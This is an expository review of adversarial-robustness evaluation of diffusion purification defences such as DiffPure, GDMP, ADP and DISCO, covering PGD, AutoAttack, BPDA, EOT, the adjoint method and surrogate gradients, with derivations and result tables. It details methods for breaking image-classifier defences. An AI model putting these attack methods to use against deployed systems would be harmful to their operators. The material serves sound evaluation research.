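# Was the Robustness of Diffusion Purification Overestimated by Weak Gradient Estimation?

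## Background: purifying images and attacking a randomised defence

Diffusion purification protects image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The defence adds random noise to every incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a neural network trained to turn noisy images back into clean ones), and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Ideally, removing the noise also removes the alteration. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known purifier, DiffPure, in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. They reported about 70% accuracy on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Other researchers later attacked DiffPure with better gradients, more steps and repeated tries, and measured far lower accuracy. Researchers have since disputed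 which of those changes explains the drop.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

Let x be an image with true label y, and let f be a classifier that scores each class and picks the one with the highest score. An image x′ is an adversarial example for x if it is within a stated distance of x and f picks a class other than y for it. The distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a harder collection of larger photographs. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 may move every red, green and blue value up or down by as many as eight levels. A person will usually see no difference between the two images.

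Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a given attack. Researchers would like to know the share of images for which no adversarial example exists within the limit, but they can't check every possibility, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the attacker can set most of them to any of 17 levels. Instead, they run an optimisation that searches for an adversarial example. An image counts as robust if the search fails, whether because no adversarial example exists or because the search was poor. A weak attack therefore inflates robust accuracy, which is why Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, treat any measured value as an upper bound on the true one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, pointed out that a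 defender would have to show that no attack can work, since one working attack refutes a defence.

Most tests of purifiers are white-box, meaning the attacker knows the whole defence, including the weights of every network. The attacker also knows the distribution of the random numbers the defence uses, but not which ones it will draw. Because a purifier draws fresh noise each time, the attacker has to look for an x′ that fools the classifier on most draws.

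### PGD and AutoAttack

The standard search is Projected Gradient Descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + η · sign ∇ₓL(f(xᵢ), y) )

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the right answer. Its gradient ∇ₓL lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises when that value rises. PGD keeps only the sign of each entry, moves every pixel value by the step size η in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection Π, which clips the result to the allowed limit. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is η = 2/255, with between 40 and 100 repetitions.

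PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it can work with wrong magnitudes but not with many wrong signs. If about half the signs are wrong, the image moves around within the limit without raising the loss much, and the defence gets a score that overstates its robustness. Researchers call this gradient masking. The defence looks robust because its gradients give the attack wrong or too little information, even though adversarial examples exist.

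PGD can fail even against a deterministic classifier. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability p that the classifier assigns to the right class. As p approaches 1, the gradient of this loss shrinks towards zero, and finite-precision arithmetic eventually rounds it to exactly zero. On one CIFAR-10 model this happened for almost every pixel value. When Croce and Hein divided the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, PGD worked again.

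Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit, halves it when progress stalls and then restarts from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The other two attacks are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which instead queries the model 5,000 times. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, by more than ten points for 13 of the models. AutoAttack has since become the default benchmark, with separate versions for deterministic and randomised defences.

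### How a diffusion purifier works

Diffusion time t runs from 0, a clean image, to 1, where practically nothing but noise is left. The purifier goes only part of the way, to a chosen time t*, and gets there in one jump:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here ε is an array of Gaussian random numbers the same size as the image, and α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds) falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, where β is a fixed noise schedule. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a common schedule of 1,000 small noising steps, on which the variance of the noise, 1 − α, is 0.012 after 30 steps and 0.606 after 300.

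The choice of t* is a compromise, because too little noise leaves the attacker's alteration in place and too much destroys the image's content. Nie and colleagues proved that as the noise grows, the distributions of attacked and clean images move steadily closer together in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This is a reason to expect some protection, but the theorem concerns whole distributions and does not guarantee protection for an individual image against an attacker who knows that noise will be added.

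The reverse process then brings the image from t* back to 0. A solver cuts the interval into N short steps of length Δ and computes, at each of them,

x(t − Δ) = x(t) + ½β(t)Δ · [x(t) + 2s(x(t), t)] + √(β(t)Δ) · z

where s is the diffusion network, which estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, and z is fresh noise. Each step calls the network once. The final image, x̂(0), goes to the classifier. Noise enters both at the start and during the reverse process, so two runs on the same input give two slightly different pictures, and sometimes two different labels.

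### What stands in the attacker's way

To attack all this with PGD one needs the full gradient, that is, the gradient of the loss with respect to the original x through every step that the purifier runs. For a single run with its random numbers held fixed, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = √α(t*) · J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Nᵀ · g

where g is the gradient of the loss at the purified image and Jₖ is the matrix of derivatives of the k-th denoising step. The noising jump costs the attacker nothing, because its derivative is just the constant √α(t*). The trouble is in the long product.

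Memory is the most practical difficulty. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every network call, so its memory use grows in proportion to N. According to Nie and colleagues, this is why the developers of earlier purifiers tested them only with black-box attacks, which use no gradients, or with attacks that used approximate gradients.

Randomness adds a second difficulty, because the gradient from one run is correct only for that run's noise. A step that raises the loss under one draw may lower it under the next. A long chain also causes problems even with unlimited memory, since the product of many matrices Jₖ can shrink towards zero or grow very large, and small numerical errors can build up.

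### BPDA and EOT

Athalye and colleagues had published answers to these difficulties well before diffusion purifiers existed. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence forwards but, on the way back, replaces an awkward component with a simpler function that behaves similarly. A purifier is supposed to return roughly the image it received, so the natural stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The approximation is then

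∇ₓL ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), taken at z = purify(x)

The attacker purifies the image, works out which change to the *purified* image would hurt the classifier, and makes that change to the *original*. This removes the product of matrices, which avoids the memory problem and the risk of vanishing gradients. Running the true purifier forwards still matters. When Athalye and colleagues used the simpler function in both directions, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

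BPDA gives the attacker no information about how a change in the input travels through the purifier. If the purifier erases or alters the attacker's change, the BPDA gradient does not reflect this, and the attacker will make much the same change at the next step. Athalye and colleagues accepted slightly inaccurate gradients and compensated with more iterations. Whether that works depends on how close the purifier is to the identity, and after a long chain of network calls it may not be close at all.

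Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles randomness by running the defence K times on the same image and averaging the K gradients, which approximates the gradient of the expected result. A random resizing defence kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. They had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%.

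An attacker can combine the two techniques by purifying the image K times, averaging the classifier's gradients at the purified images, and applying the average to the original image. By 2020 this combination, BPDA+EOT, was the usual test for a randomised purifier.

### The state of belief in early 2022

Athalye and colleagues had already examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on broken, random or vanishing gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The six included PixelDefend, an early purifier that looked for the most probable image close to the input. Its designers had ruled out an end-to-end attack because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, and claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced this to 9%. Athalye and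 colleagues also listed symptoms of gradient masking, such as a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, or an attack that does not always succeed even with no limit on the change to the image. They argued that slowing an attack from one second per image to ten does not make the model more robust.

In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) applied these lessons to a purifier based on Langevin dynamics, which moves an image in small steps towards regions that a generative model considers probable and adds a little noise each time. The purifier needed about 1,500 steps, and 100 or fewer gave almost no protection. Using BPDA+EOT with 50 attack steps, 15 purifications per gradient and five restarts, they measured 54.90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.12% on clean images. One evaluation of the test set took two and a half days on four graphics cards. They described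 BPDA+EOT as the strongest known attack on defences that preprocess the input, and did not report a full-gradient attack.

A randomised defence may misclassify a borderline image on a single draw by chance rather than because of the attack. Hill and colleagues therefore defined the defence's answer as the class with the highest score averaged over many purifications, and counted an image as broken only if the average over 150 of them was wrong. They found that when they averaged over only about ten, the labels of many images still changed between repeated evaluations.

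*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) came closer to DiffPure's method. The defence added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, about eight times the attacker's limit, then removed it in at most ten deterministic steps that followed the output of a denoising network. It averaged the classifier's answers over ten runs. Under BPDA+EOT with 100 attack steps and 15 draws per gradient, robust accuracy was 69.71%. More draws gradually strengthened the attack. With 40 steps, robust accuracy fell from 76.46% with one draw to 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50.

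Yoon and colleagues list a full-gradient attack among those they considered, but report no result for it among their adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. Their results also contain one of the symptoms from 2018. Against a version of the purifier without the initial noise, BPDA left 76.87% accuracy, while SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries alone, left 47.6%. Yoon and colleagues took this as an argument for adding the noise, and with noise SPSA did become the weaker attack (80.80%). But the gap without noise also suggested that BPDA could miss many adversarial examples on this type of purifier.

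Croce and colleagues then attacked the same defence without BPDA, which they noted was unnecessary because the purifier consists of ordinary network calls that can be differentiated directly. Using the true gradient, 200 draws per gradient and only ten steps of APGD, they measured a robust accuracy of 33.7% on 1,000 images, down from the reported 69.71%. Although the numbers of draws and steps also changed, most of the drop probably came from the gradient. Going from 15 draws to 50 had lowered accuracy by less than three points under BPDA, so the extra averaging is unlikely to explain a fall of 36, and their attack used a tenth as many steps. The purifier still protected a third of the images, at least against this attack, since the unprotected classifier scored 0% under attack.

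Yoon's was one of nine defences in the study, all of which do some optimisation or adaptation at test time. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all nine, and less than half the published figure for four. Croce and colleagues recommended attacking the full defence with its real gradient where possible, and using BPDA only when the gradient is missing or useless. When BPDA is used, the choice of approximation matters. Against another purifier, with a published robust accuracy of 51.02%, they averaged gradients over the intermediate and final images of the purification, ran 1,000 iterations, and reduced the accuracy to 3.7%. They warned that BPDA with the identity can be weaker against procedures made of many iterations, such as diffusion purification. Yoon's purifier had been short enough to differentiate directly, but the reverse process of a diffusion model generally takes many more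 steps, and by the start of 2022 nobody had tested a diffusion purifier with its full gradient.

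## DiffPure and the adjoint method, 2022

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with a gradient computed through every step of the purifier. This let them run AutoAttack against it and compare the result with adversarial training, the standard defence, which trains a classifier on attacked images. They computed the gradient with the adjoint method, whose memory use does not grow with the number of denoising steps. The robust accuracy they reported is reliable only to the extent that this gradient is accurate.

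### The claim and the test

On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues noised each image up to t* = 0.1, removed the noise in 100 steps of length 0.001, and classified the result with a standard WideResNet-28-10. The system correctly labelled 89.02% of clean images and 70.64% of images attacked with perturbations of up to 8/255. On ImageNet they used t* = 0.15 and perturbations of up to 4/255. The table compares the results with those of the best adversarially trained classifier of the same type that used no extra training data.

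| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy, DiffPure (%) | Robust accuracy, DiffPure (%) | Robust accuracy, best adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.02 | 70.64 | 65.24 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 67.79 | 40.93 | 37.89 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.16 | 44.39 | 39.25 |
| ImageNet | DeiT-S | 73.63 | 43.18 | 35.50 |

DiffPure was also attractive in practice because neither its diffusion model nor its classifier was trained on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against them, but only 19.2% against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the Euclidean length of the change, and 4.8% against StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly out of place. With a ResNet-50 classifier and t* = 0.125, DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% on the same three attacks.

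For the main result they used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, which consists of two APGD attacks, and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications (EOT). They also ran the standard version, which lowered accuracy further in a few cases, and reported the lower accuracy of the two. Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy stopped falling once they averaged about five purifications, so 20 seemed to be enough. But averaging only cancels errors that vary between purifications, so accuracy would also level off if the gradient had the same error every time.

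Purifying and classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 10.56 seconds on an NVIDIA V100 graphics card, against 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone, so Nie and colleagues attacked a fixed random subset of 512 test images. A score near 70% on 512 images has a sampling margin of about four points either way. The ±0.39 they report for their 70.64% score excludes this sampling error because the subset was fixed. The subset was also slightly easier than the full test set, as several of the adversarially trained classifiers scored two or three points higher on it. DiffPure and the classifiers it was compared with were tested on the same images, which makes its 5.4-point lead on CIFAR-10 fairly credible as a measurement. Its three-point lead with ResNet-50 on ImageNet is less secure.

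### The theoretical case

Two theorems accompany these results. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The first theorem gives the rate at which their Kullback–Leibler divergence changes:

d/dt KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = −½β(t) · E‖∇log p_t(x) − ∇log q_t(x)‖²

where E averages over x drawn from p_t. The proof takes the equation for how diffusion spreads probability and integrates by parts. The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence falls until the two distributions coincide.

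This theorem supports purification. The denoiser applies the same random procedure to clean and attacked images, so it cannot increase the divergence between their distributions. If the divergence at t* were tiny for the images of each class, the classifier would be almost as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.02 would limit the loss of accuracy to ten percentage points. However, the theorem only gives the direction of change, and Nie and colleagues do not estimate how much divergence is left at t* = 0.1.

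At t* = 0.1, the divergence between a noised clean image and its noised attacked version is still about 52 if the attack moves all 3,072 pixel values by the full limit of 8/255. Diffusion models of this kind rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, so the limit becomes 16/255 and the perturbation δ has a Euclidean length of 3.48. The noise variance, 1 − α, is 0.104, and the divergence is α‖δ‖²/(2(1 − α)). Someone who knew the perturbation could tell the two noised images apart by a margin of ten standard deviations. This is compatible with the theorem, because mixing many images together hides differences between individual ones. But an attacker works on one image at a time, and most of the perturbation is still in the denoiser's input, where it can affect the output.

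The second theorem concerns how far the purified image x̂(0) can end up from the clean image x. Assuming that the diffusion network's output has length at most ½C_s, then with probability at least 1 − δ₀,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where ε_a is the adversarial perturbation, γ is half the integral of β from 0 to t*, and C_δ is a constant that depends on the number of pixel values and on δ₀. Nie and colleagues use the bound to explain why t* should not be too large, since the last two terms grow with it. It is no use for showing that purification removes a perturbation. Its smallest value is ‖ε_a‖, which it reaches at t* = 0, when there is no purification at all. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, with a probability of 95%, the middle term alone comes to about 27.5, roughly eight times the length of the largest perturbation allowed.

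Neither theorem covers an attacker who differentiates through the purifier. The informal reasoning behind them is that a perturbation is fine local structure that noise washes out. This may well be true of perturbations made for the classifier alone, but an attacker with the full gradient looks for a change to the input that still moves the *purified* image towards a wrong label. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argued in *DiffBreak* that such attacks act on the diffusion model itself, so that its outputs no longer follow the distribution of natural images.

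### Deriving the adjoint equation

The reverse process is a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that changes continuously through drift and random noise. The purifier's denoising steps solve it approximately. A step of length Δ adds Δ · h(x(t), t) and random noise to the image, where h(x, t) = ½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)] is the drift.

The attacker wants a(t) = ∂L/∂x(t), the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at time t. At the end of the purification, a(0) is simply the classifier's gradient g at the purified image. The strength of the random kick does not depend on x, so once its random numbers are fixed the kick contributes nothing to the derivative, and the derivative of the whole step is I + Δ · H, where I is the identity matrix and H(x, t) is the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to x. The chain rule gives

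a(t) = a(t − Δ) + Δ · H(x(t), t)ᵀ a(t − Δ)

This is ordinary backpropagation. It starts at a(0) and works up to a(t*), against the order in which the purifier ran. Moving a(t − Δ) to the left, dividing by Δ and letting Δ shrink to zero turns it into a differential equation:

da/dt = H(x(t), t)ᵀ a,  a(0) = g

The equation still contains x(t), the image at every intermediate time. Backpropagation stores those images, while the adjoint method recomputes them. It starts from the purified image x̂(0) and solves the reverse process in the opposite direction, with the same random kicks, alongside the equation for a:

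dx = −h(x, t) dt − √β(t) dw
da = H(x, t)ᵀ a dt

Here w is the random path that the purifier used. Nie and colleagues call this pair the augmented equation. A solver carries x and a together from time 0 to t*, and multiplying a(t*) by √α(t*) accounts for the initial noising and gives the gradient for the original image. Each step needs one call to the network and one vector–Jacobian product, which computes Hᵀa without building the matrix H (3,072 × 3,072 for CIFAR-10). The solver needs to keep only the current x and a, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

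Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) popularized the adjoint method in machine learning for equations without noise, in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*. Li, Wong and colleagues (2020) extended it to equations with noise, in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations*. Their main practical difficulty was replaying the random path, because storing it takes memory. They solved this with a procedure that regenerates the path at any moment from a single random seed. By their accounting, for a process of L steps, backpropagation uses memory proportional to L, while the adjoint method uses constant memory but increases the running time from order L to order L log L. Nie and colleagues used the resulting software library.

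The formula in the DiffPure paper has the wrong sign in front of Hᵀa. As printed, it would give a gradient of about 2.04 in the worked example below, instead of the correct 0.49. This is probably a misprint that did not affect the experiments, since the library derives the equation itself and the paper's numerical check converges to the right value.

### What finite steps change

Backpropagation differentiates the program that ran, while the adjoint method differentiates an ideal continuous process and then approximates the result. The two gradients agree in the limit of infinitely small steps but can differ when the steps are finite. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) calls the first approach "discretise-then-optimise" and the second "optimise-then-discretise", and warns against writing simply "the adjoint method" because researchers have used that name for both. An attacker needs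 the gradient of the program, since the program is what will classify the image.

Part of the discrepancy comes from where the solver evaluates H. The backpropagation formula above uses H at x(t), the image from which the denoising step started. A simple solver for the augmented equation runs the step in reverse, starting from x(t − Δ), and uses H there. According to *A memory-efficient neural ODE framework based on high-level adjoint differentiation* (2022), the resulting error in a single step shrinks with the square of the step size, but errors accumulate over the whole solution.

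The recomputed path is a more serious problem. The augmented equation assumes that solving for x in the opposite direction leads back through the same images. Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019) showed in *ANODE* that this can fail badly for neural networks. Their first example was the equation dz/dt = −100z, whose solutions all shrink rapidly towards zero. It is easy to solve forwards, but solving it backwards makes small errors grow exponentially, and returning to within 1% of the starting point took about 200,000 steps. With −10,000 in place of −100, no number of steps was enough in double-precision arithmetic. When they passed an image through one network layer and solved backwards, the result was nothing like the original image, even with adaptive step sizes.

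A purifier is supposed to erase a perturbation by shrinking differences between inputs. If it shrinks differences in some direction to a tenth of their size, solving backwards magnifies errors in that direction tenfold. So the better a purifier removes small changes, the harder it is to retrace its path, and the less reliable the adjoint gradient may become. How much this matters for a given diffusion model is an empirical question. Li and colleagues proved that their gradient converges to the true one as the step size goes to zero, and its error fell with the step size on test problems with known answers. They left the rate of convergence for general solvers open, so their theorem gives no error estimate for DiffPure's steps of 0.001.

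### A worked example in one dimension

To check the method, Nie and colleagues applied it to a problem simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that an "image" is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². After noising to time t its variance is σ_t² = 1 − (1 − σ₀²)α(t), and the ideal diffusion network has an exact formula, s(x, t) = −(x − μ_t)/σ_t², where μ_t is the mean at time t. The derivative of the purified number x(0) with respect to the noised number x(t*) is

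∂x(0)/∂x(t*) = σ₀²√α / (1 − α + σ₀²α),  with α taken at t*

In this example, μ₀ = 0, σ₀² = 0.1, t* = 0.1, and β follows the usual schedule, rising linearly from 0.1 at t = 0 to 20 at t = 1. The integral of β from 0 to 0.1 is 0.1095, so α = e^(−0.1095) = 0.896 and √α = 0.947. The exact gradient is 0.0947/0.1933 = 0.490.

If the purifier takes only five steps of 0.02, each step multiplies the gradient by 1 + 0.02 · H, where H in this example is the single number ½β(t)(1 − 2/σ_t²). The table gives this factor at the six times where the steps begin or end.

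| t | β(t) | σ_t² | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.981 |
| 0.02 | 0.498 | 0.105 | 0.910 |
| 0.04 | 0.896 | 0.118 | 0.857 |
| 0.06 | 1.294 | 0.137 | 0.824 |
| 0.08 | 1.692 | 0.162 | 0.808 |
| 0.10 | 2.090 | 0.193 | 0.805 |

The purifier starts its steps at t = 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, so backpropagation multiplies the factors for those times and gets 0.418. The adjoint solver starts its steps at t = 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, so its product is 0.510.

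The adjoint's answer is closer to the exact 0.490, but it is less useful to an attacker because the five-step purifier multiplies a small change in x(t*) by 0.418, which the adjoint overstates by 22%. Smaller steps shrink the gap. With 100 steps, as in DiffPure, backpropagation gives about 0.486 and the adjoint about 0.490, less than 1% apart. Nie and colleagues ran the adjoint for five values of σ₀² between 0.01 and 1.0 and found that its error relative to the exact gradient fell steadily as the steps shrank. They concluded that the adjoint gradient will closely match the true gradient when the step size is small.

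The conclusion is right for this example, but an attack on images can go wrong in ways that the example cannot reproduce. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so in one dimension the values 0.490, 0.418 and 0.510 would all produce the same attack. With 3,072 pixel values, the gradient for each one is a sum of contributions from many pixels of the purified image, and these contributions partly cancel. Suppose that two of them are +0.50 and −0.45, for a total of +0.05. If the solver gets the first right but overstates the second by 22%, the total becomes about −0.05 and PGD moves that pixel value the wrong way.

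The example also avoids the problem of retracing the path. Its diffusion network is a linear function of x, so H depends on the time but not on x, and the solver could reconstruct every intermediate x wrongly and still return the same gradient. For a real diffusion network, H changes with the image, so a wrong path gives wrong derivatives. Gholami and colleagues had already found that success on a simple test can be misleading in this way. Solving backwards gave good accuracy for networks trained on handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-10, networks trained this way did noticeably worse than those trained with correct gradients, and with one common solver the training diverged in the first pass through the data.

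### Evidence against gradient masking

Nie and colleagues expected reviewers to suspect gradient masking and offered several pieces of evidence against it. The most direct was DiffPure's accuracy under Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier kept 0.33% accuracy under Square Attack and DiffPure kept 85.42%. Under the full AutoAttack, DiffPure kept 70.64%. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, DiffPure kept 62.88% under Square Attack and 40.93% under AutoAttack. They wrote that these results "directly show DiffPure's insensitivity to gradient masking".

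This is too strong. Square Attack could have exposed masking by beating the gradient attack, but its failure to do so only shows that the adjoint gradients carried some useful information. DiffPure's clean accuracy was 89.02%, and Square Attack lowered accuracy by fewer than four points, which a gradient attack with many wrong signs could still beat. Square Attack is also likely to be weaker against a randomised purifier, because it decides whether to keep a patch by comparing two loss values. When each value comes from a different random purification, it will keep some useless patches by luck and reject some good ones.

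The earlier purifier of Yoon and colleagues had also been more robust to a query-only attack than to BPDA, but attacks using the true gradient cut its robust accuracy by more than half.

The comparison with BPDA is better evidence in DiffPure's favour. BPDA+EOT, which skips the purifier when computing the gradient, left DiffPure with 81.40% robust accuracy at t* = 0.1, about eleven points more than AutoAttack with the adjoint gradient. Part of this difference may come from the attacks, since AutoAttack combines several and tunes its own step size. But it fits the view that the adjoint gradient captured information about the purifier that BPDA missed. The comparison doesn't show how much the adjoint gradient also missed.

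Nie and colleagues also attacked the diffusion model alone, by searching for inputs that purification changed as much as possible. Accuracy under APGD was 85.04% in this test, compared with 75.91% when APGD attacked the whole defence. They concluded that the diffusion model was not an easy target. But this attack depends entirely on the gradient through the purifier, so an error in that gradient would weaken it more than any other attack in the paper.

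In their last check, they reduced the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 and observed that robust accuracy "barely change[d]", although they give no figures. This is reasonable evidence that a coarse step was not the main source of error, since a step ten times smaller should have strengthened the attack if it had been. It is much weaker evidence that the gradient was correct, because some errors do not shrink with the step size, such as rounding errors that grow when the solver retraces a strongly contracting path, a random path that does not match the one the purifier used, or a mistake in the code. The smaller step also changes the defence as well as the attack, because the purifier takes 1,000 steps instead of 100.

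Better checks were available with modest compute. One is to shorten the reverse process until ordinary backpropagation fits in memory, then compare its gradient with the adjoint gradient pixel by pixel and count how many signs agree. Another works on the full-length process. With the random numbers held fixed, moving the input a small distance η in a direction v should change the loss by about η · vᵀ∇ₓL. Measuring the actual change takes two runs of the purifier per direction and no stored intermediate results. The DiffPure paper reports neither check. When Lee and Kim compared the adjoint with a different gradient the following year, they measured 74.38% robust accuracy with the adjoint and 46.84% with theirs.

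### A deterministic reverse process

Nie and colleagues also asked which parts of the purifier were responsible for its robustness. For any diffusion model there is an ordinary differential equation, without random kicks, that produces the same distribution of images at each time as the stochastic reverse process:

dx = −½β(t)[x + s(x, t)] dt

The DiffPure paper also tested a variant that kept the random initial noising but replaced the stochastic reverse process with a deterministic one. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. A third variant used the same diffusion network but ran Langevin dynamics directly on the input, much as earlier purifiers had done. It reached 38.54% robust accuracy after a search over 96 combinations of settings.

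They suggested that the deterministic process was weaker because the attacker faced less randomness. They also tried adding randomness by drawing t* from a range around 0.1 for each purification. A spread of 0.015 either way gave 72.14% and a spread of 0.025 gave 69.21%, both within the run-to-run variation of the original 70.64%.

The drop to 39.86% may also reflect a more accurate gradient, because without random kicks the adjoint solver has no random path to replay. The experiment does not show whether the 31-point gap came from lost protection, a better attack, or both. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) later examined the first possibility and attributed most of DiffPure's robustness to randomness instead of to the shrinking divergence in the first theorem.

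## Surrogate gradients and the first large drop, 2023

In an ICCV 2023 paper, Lee and Kim re-tested DiffPure and several similar defences. They replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened copy of the purifier, and AutoAttack with a long PGD attack. DiffPure had 46.84% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the 70.64% Nie and colleagues had reported.

### The surrogate process

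Ordinary backpropagation through DiffPure would have to store the intermediate results of 100 network calls. Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient of a similar but shorter purifier, which they called a surrogate process. It adds the same noise to the image and removes the same total amount, but in fewer and longer steps. DiffPure takes 100 steps of 0.001 from t* = 0.1 back to 0, and their surrogate takes 20 steps of 0.005. The intermediate results of 20 network calls fit in a graphics card's memory, so backpropagation can compute the surrogate's gradient exactly.

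At each step of the attack, the attacker adds noise to the current image, runs the 20-step surrogate, classifies the result and backpropagates the loss to the image. The attacker does this 20 times with fresh noise, averages the gradients and makes one PGD update. After the last update, the image goes through the full 100-step DiffPure, and only the classification of that output counts towards the score. A poor surrogate can therefore weaken the attack, but it can't make the defence look less robust than it is.

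Unlike BPDA with the identity, the surrogate accounts for how a change in the image passes through the noising and denoising. It replaces the purifier in both the forward and backward passes, which Athalye and colleagues had warned against. This still works because the surrogate and the real purifier are approximate solutions of the same differential equation, differing only in step size.

In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the 100-step purifier multiplies a small change in the noised number by about 0.486. The table compares this factor with those of three shorter versions, to give a rough idea of how close they are to the full purifier. It also lists the robust accuracy that Lee and Kim measured when they attacked the real DiffPure with surrogates of those lengths.

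| Surrogate steps | Step size | Gradient in the one-dimensional example | Measured robust accuracy of DiffPure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.005 | 0.472 | 46.84 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.454 | 50.12 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.400 | 62.93 |

The 20-step gradient is 3% too small and the four-step gradient is 18% too small. The attacks on real images also got weaker as the steps got longer, and accuracy was 16 points higher under the attack with the four-step surrogate than under the one with the 20-step surrogate.

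Even the shorter surrogate process calls the diffusion network 80,000 times for each image, with 200 PGD steps and 20 purifications per step. The full 100-step purifier would need 400,000 calls. Lee and Kim estimated that a single evaluation with 30 network calls per purification would take almost ten days on one A100 graphics card.

### The re-evaluation

Like Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim used a fixed random subset of 512 CIFAR-10 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their main attack, PGD+EOT, took 200 steps of size 0.007 and averaged each gradient over 20 purifications. They ran each test five times. The table shows the robust accuracy of four defences, first with the kind of gradient their developers had used and then with direct backpropagation.

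| Defence | Developers' gradient | Robust accuracy (%) | Lee and Kim's gradient | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38 | Surrogate | 46.84 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59 | Surrogate | 24.06 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91 | Full | 33.48 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18 | Full | 0 |

ADP, the purifier of Yoon and colleagues, runs for at most eight steps in this test, so Lee and Kim could backpropagate through all of it. Their ADP result is the best supported in the table. Their BPDA score of 66.91% is close to the published 69.71%, so they probably reproduced the defence correctly. Their score with full backpropagation, 33.48%, almost matches the 33.7% that Croce and colleagues measured with far fewer attack steps and more draws per gradient.

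GDMP is a diffusion purifier like DiffPure, but it purifies the image four times in a row and pulls it towards a noised copy of the input at each denoising step to preserve its content. If the input has been attacked, this pull could also preserve some of the perturbation. Each round uses only 36 of the 1,000 noising steps, which adds noise with a variance of about 0.016, compared with 0.104 for DiffPure. Lee and Kim kept the four rounds in their surrogate but cut the denoising steps in each from 36 to six, which reduced the total number of network calls from 144 to 24.

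GDMP's originally claimed robust accuracy was 90.10%. BPDA lowered this to 75.59%, and PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients lowered it to 24.06%. The BPDA attacks ran for 100 steps, half as many as PGD+EOT, but that is unlikely to explain much of the 51-point difference.

DISCO uses a small network to estimate each pixel's original colour and passes the repaired image to the classifier, with no diffusion model involved. Its developers had tested it with BPDA, although the whole network can be differentiated directly. Lee and Kim used the exact gradient in the standard version of AutoAttack, since DISCO involves no randomness, and its robust accuracy fell to zero. All of its apparent robustness had come from a poor gradient. DiffPure lost much of its score but still classified nearly half the images correctly.

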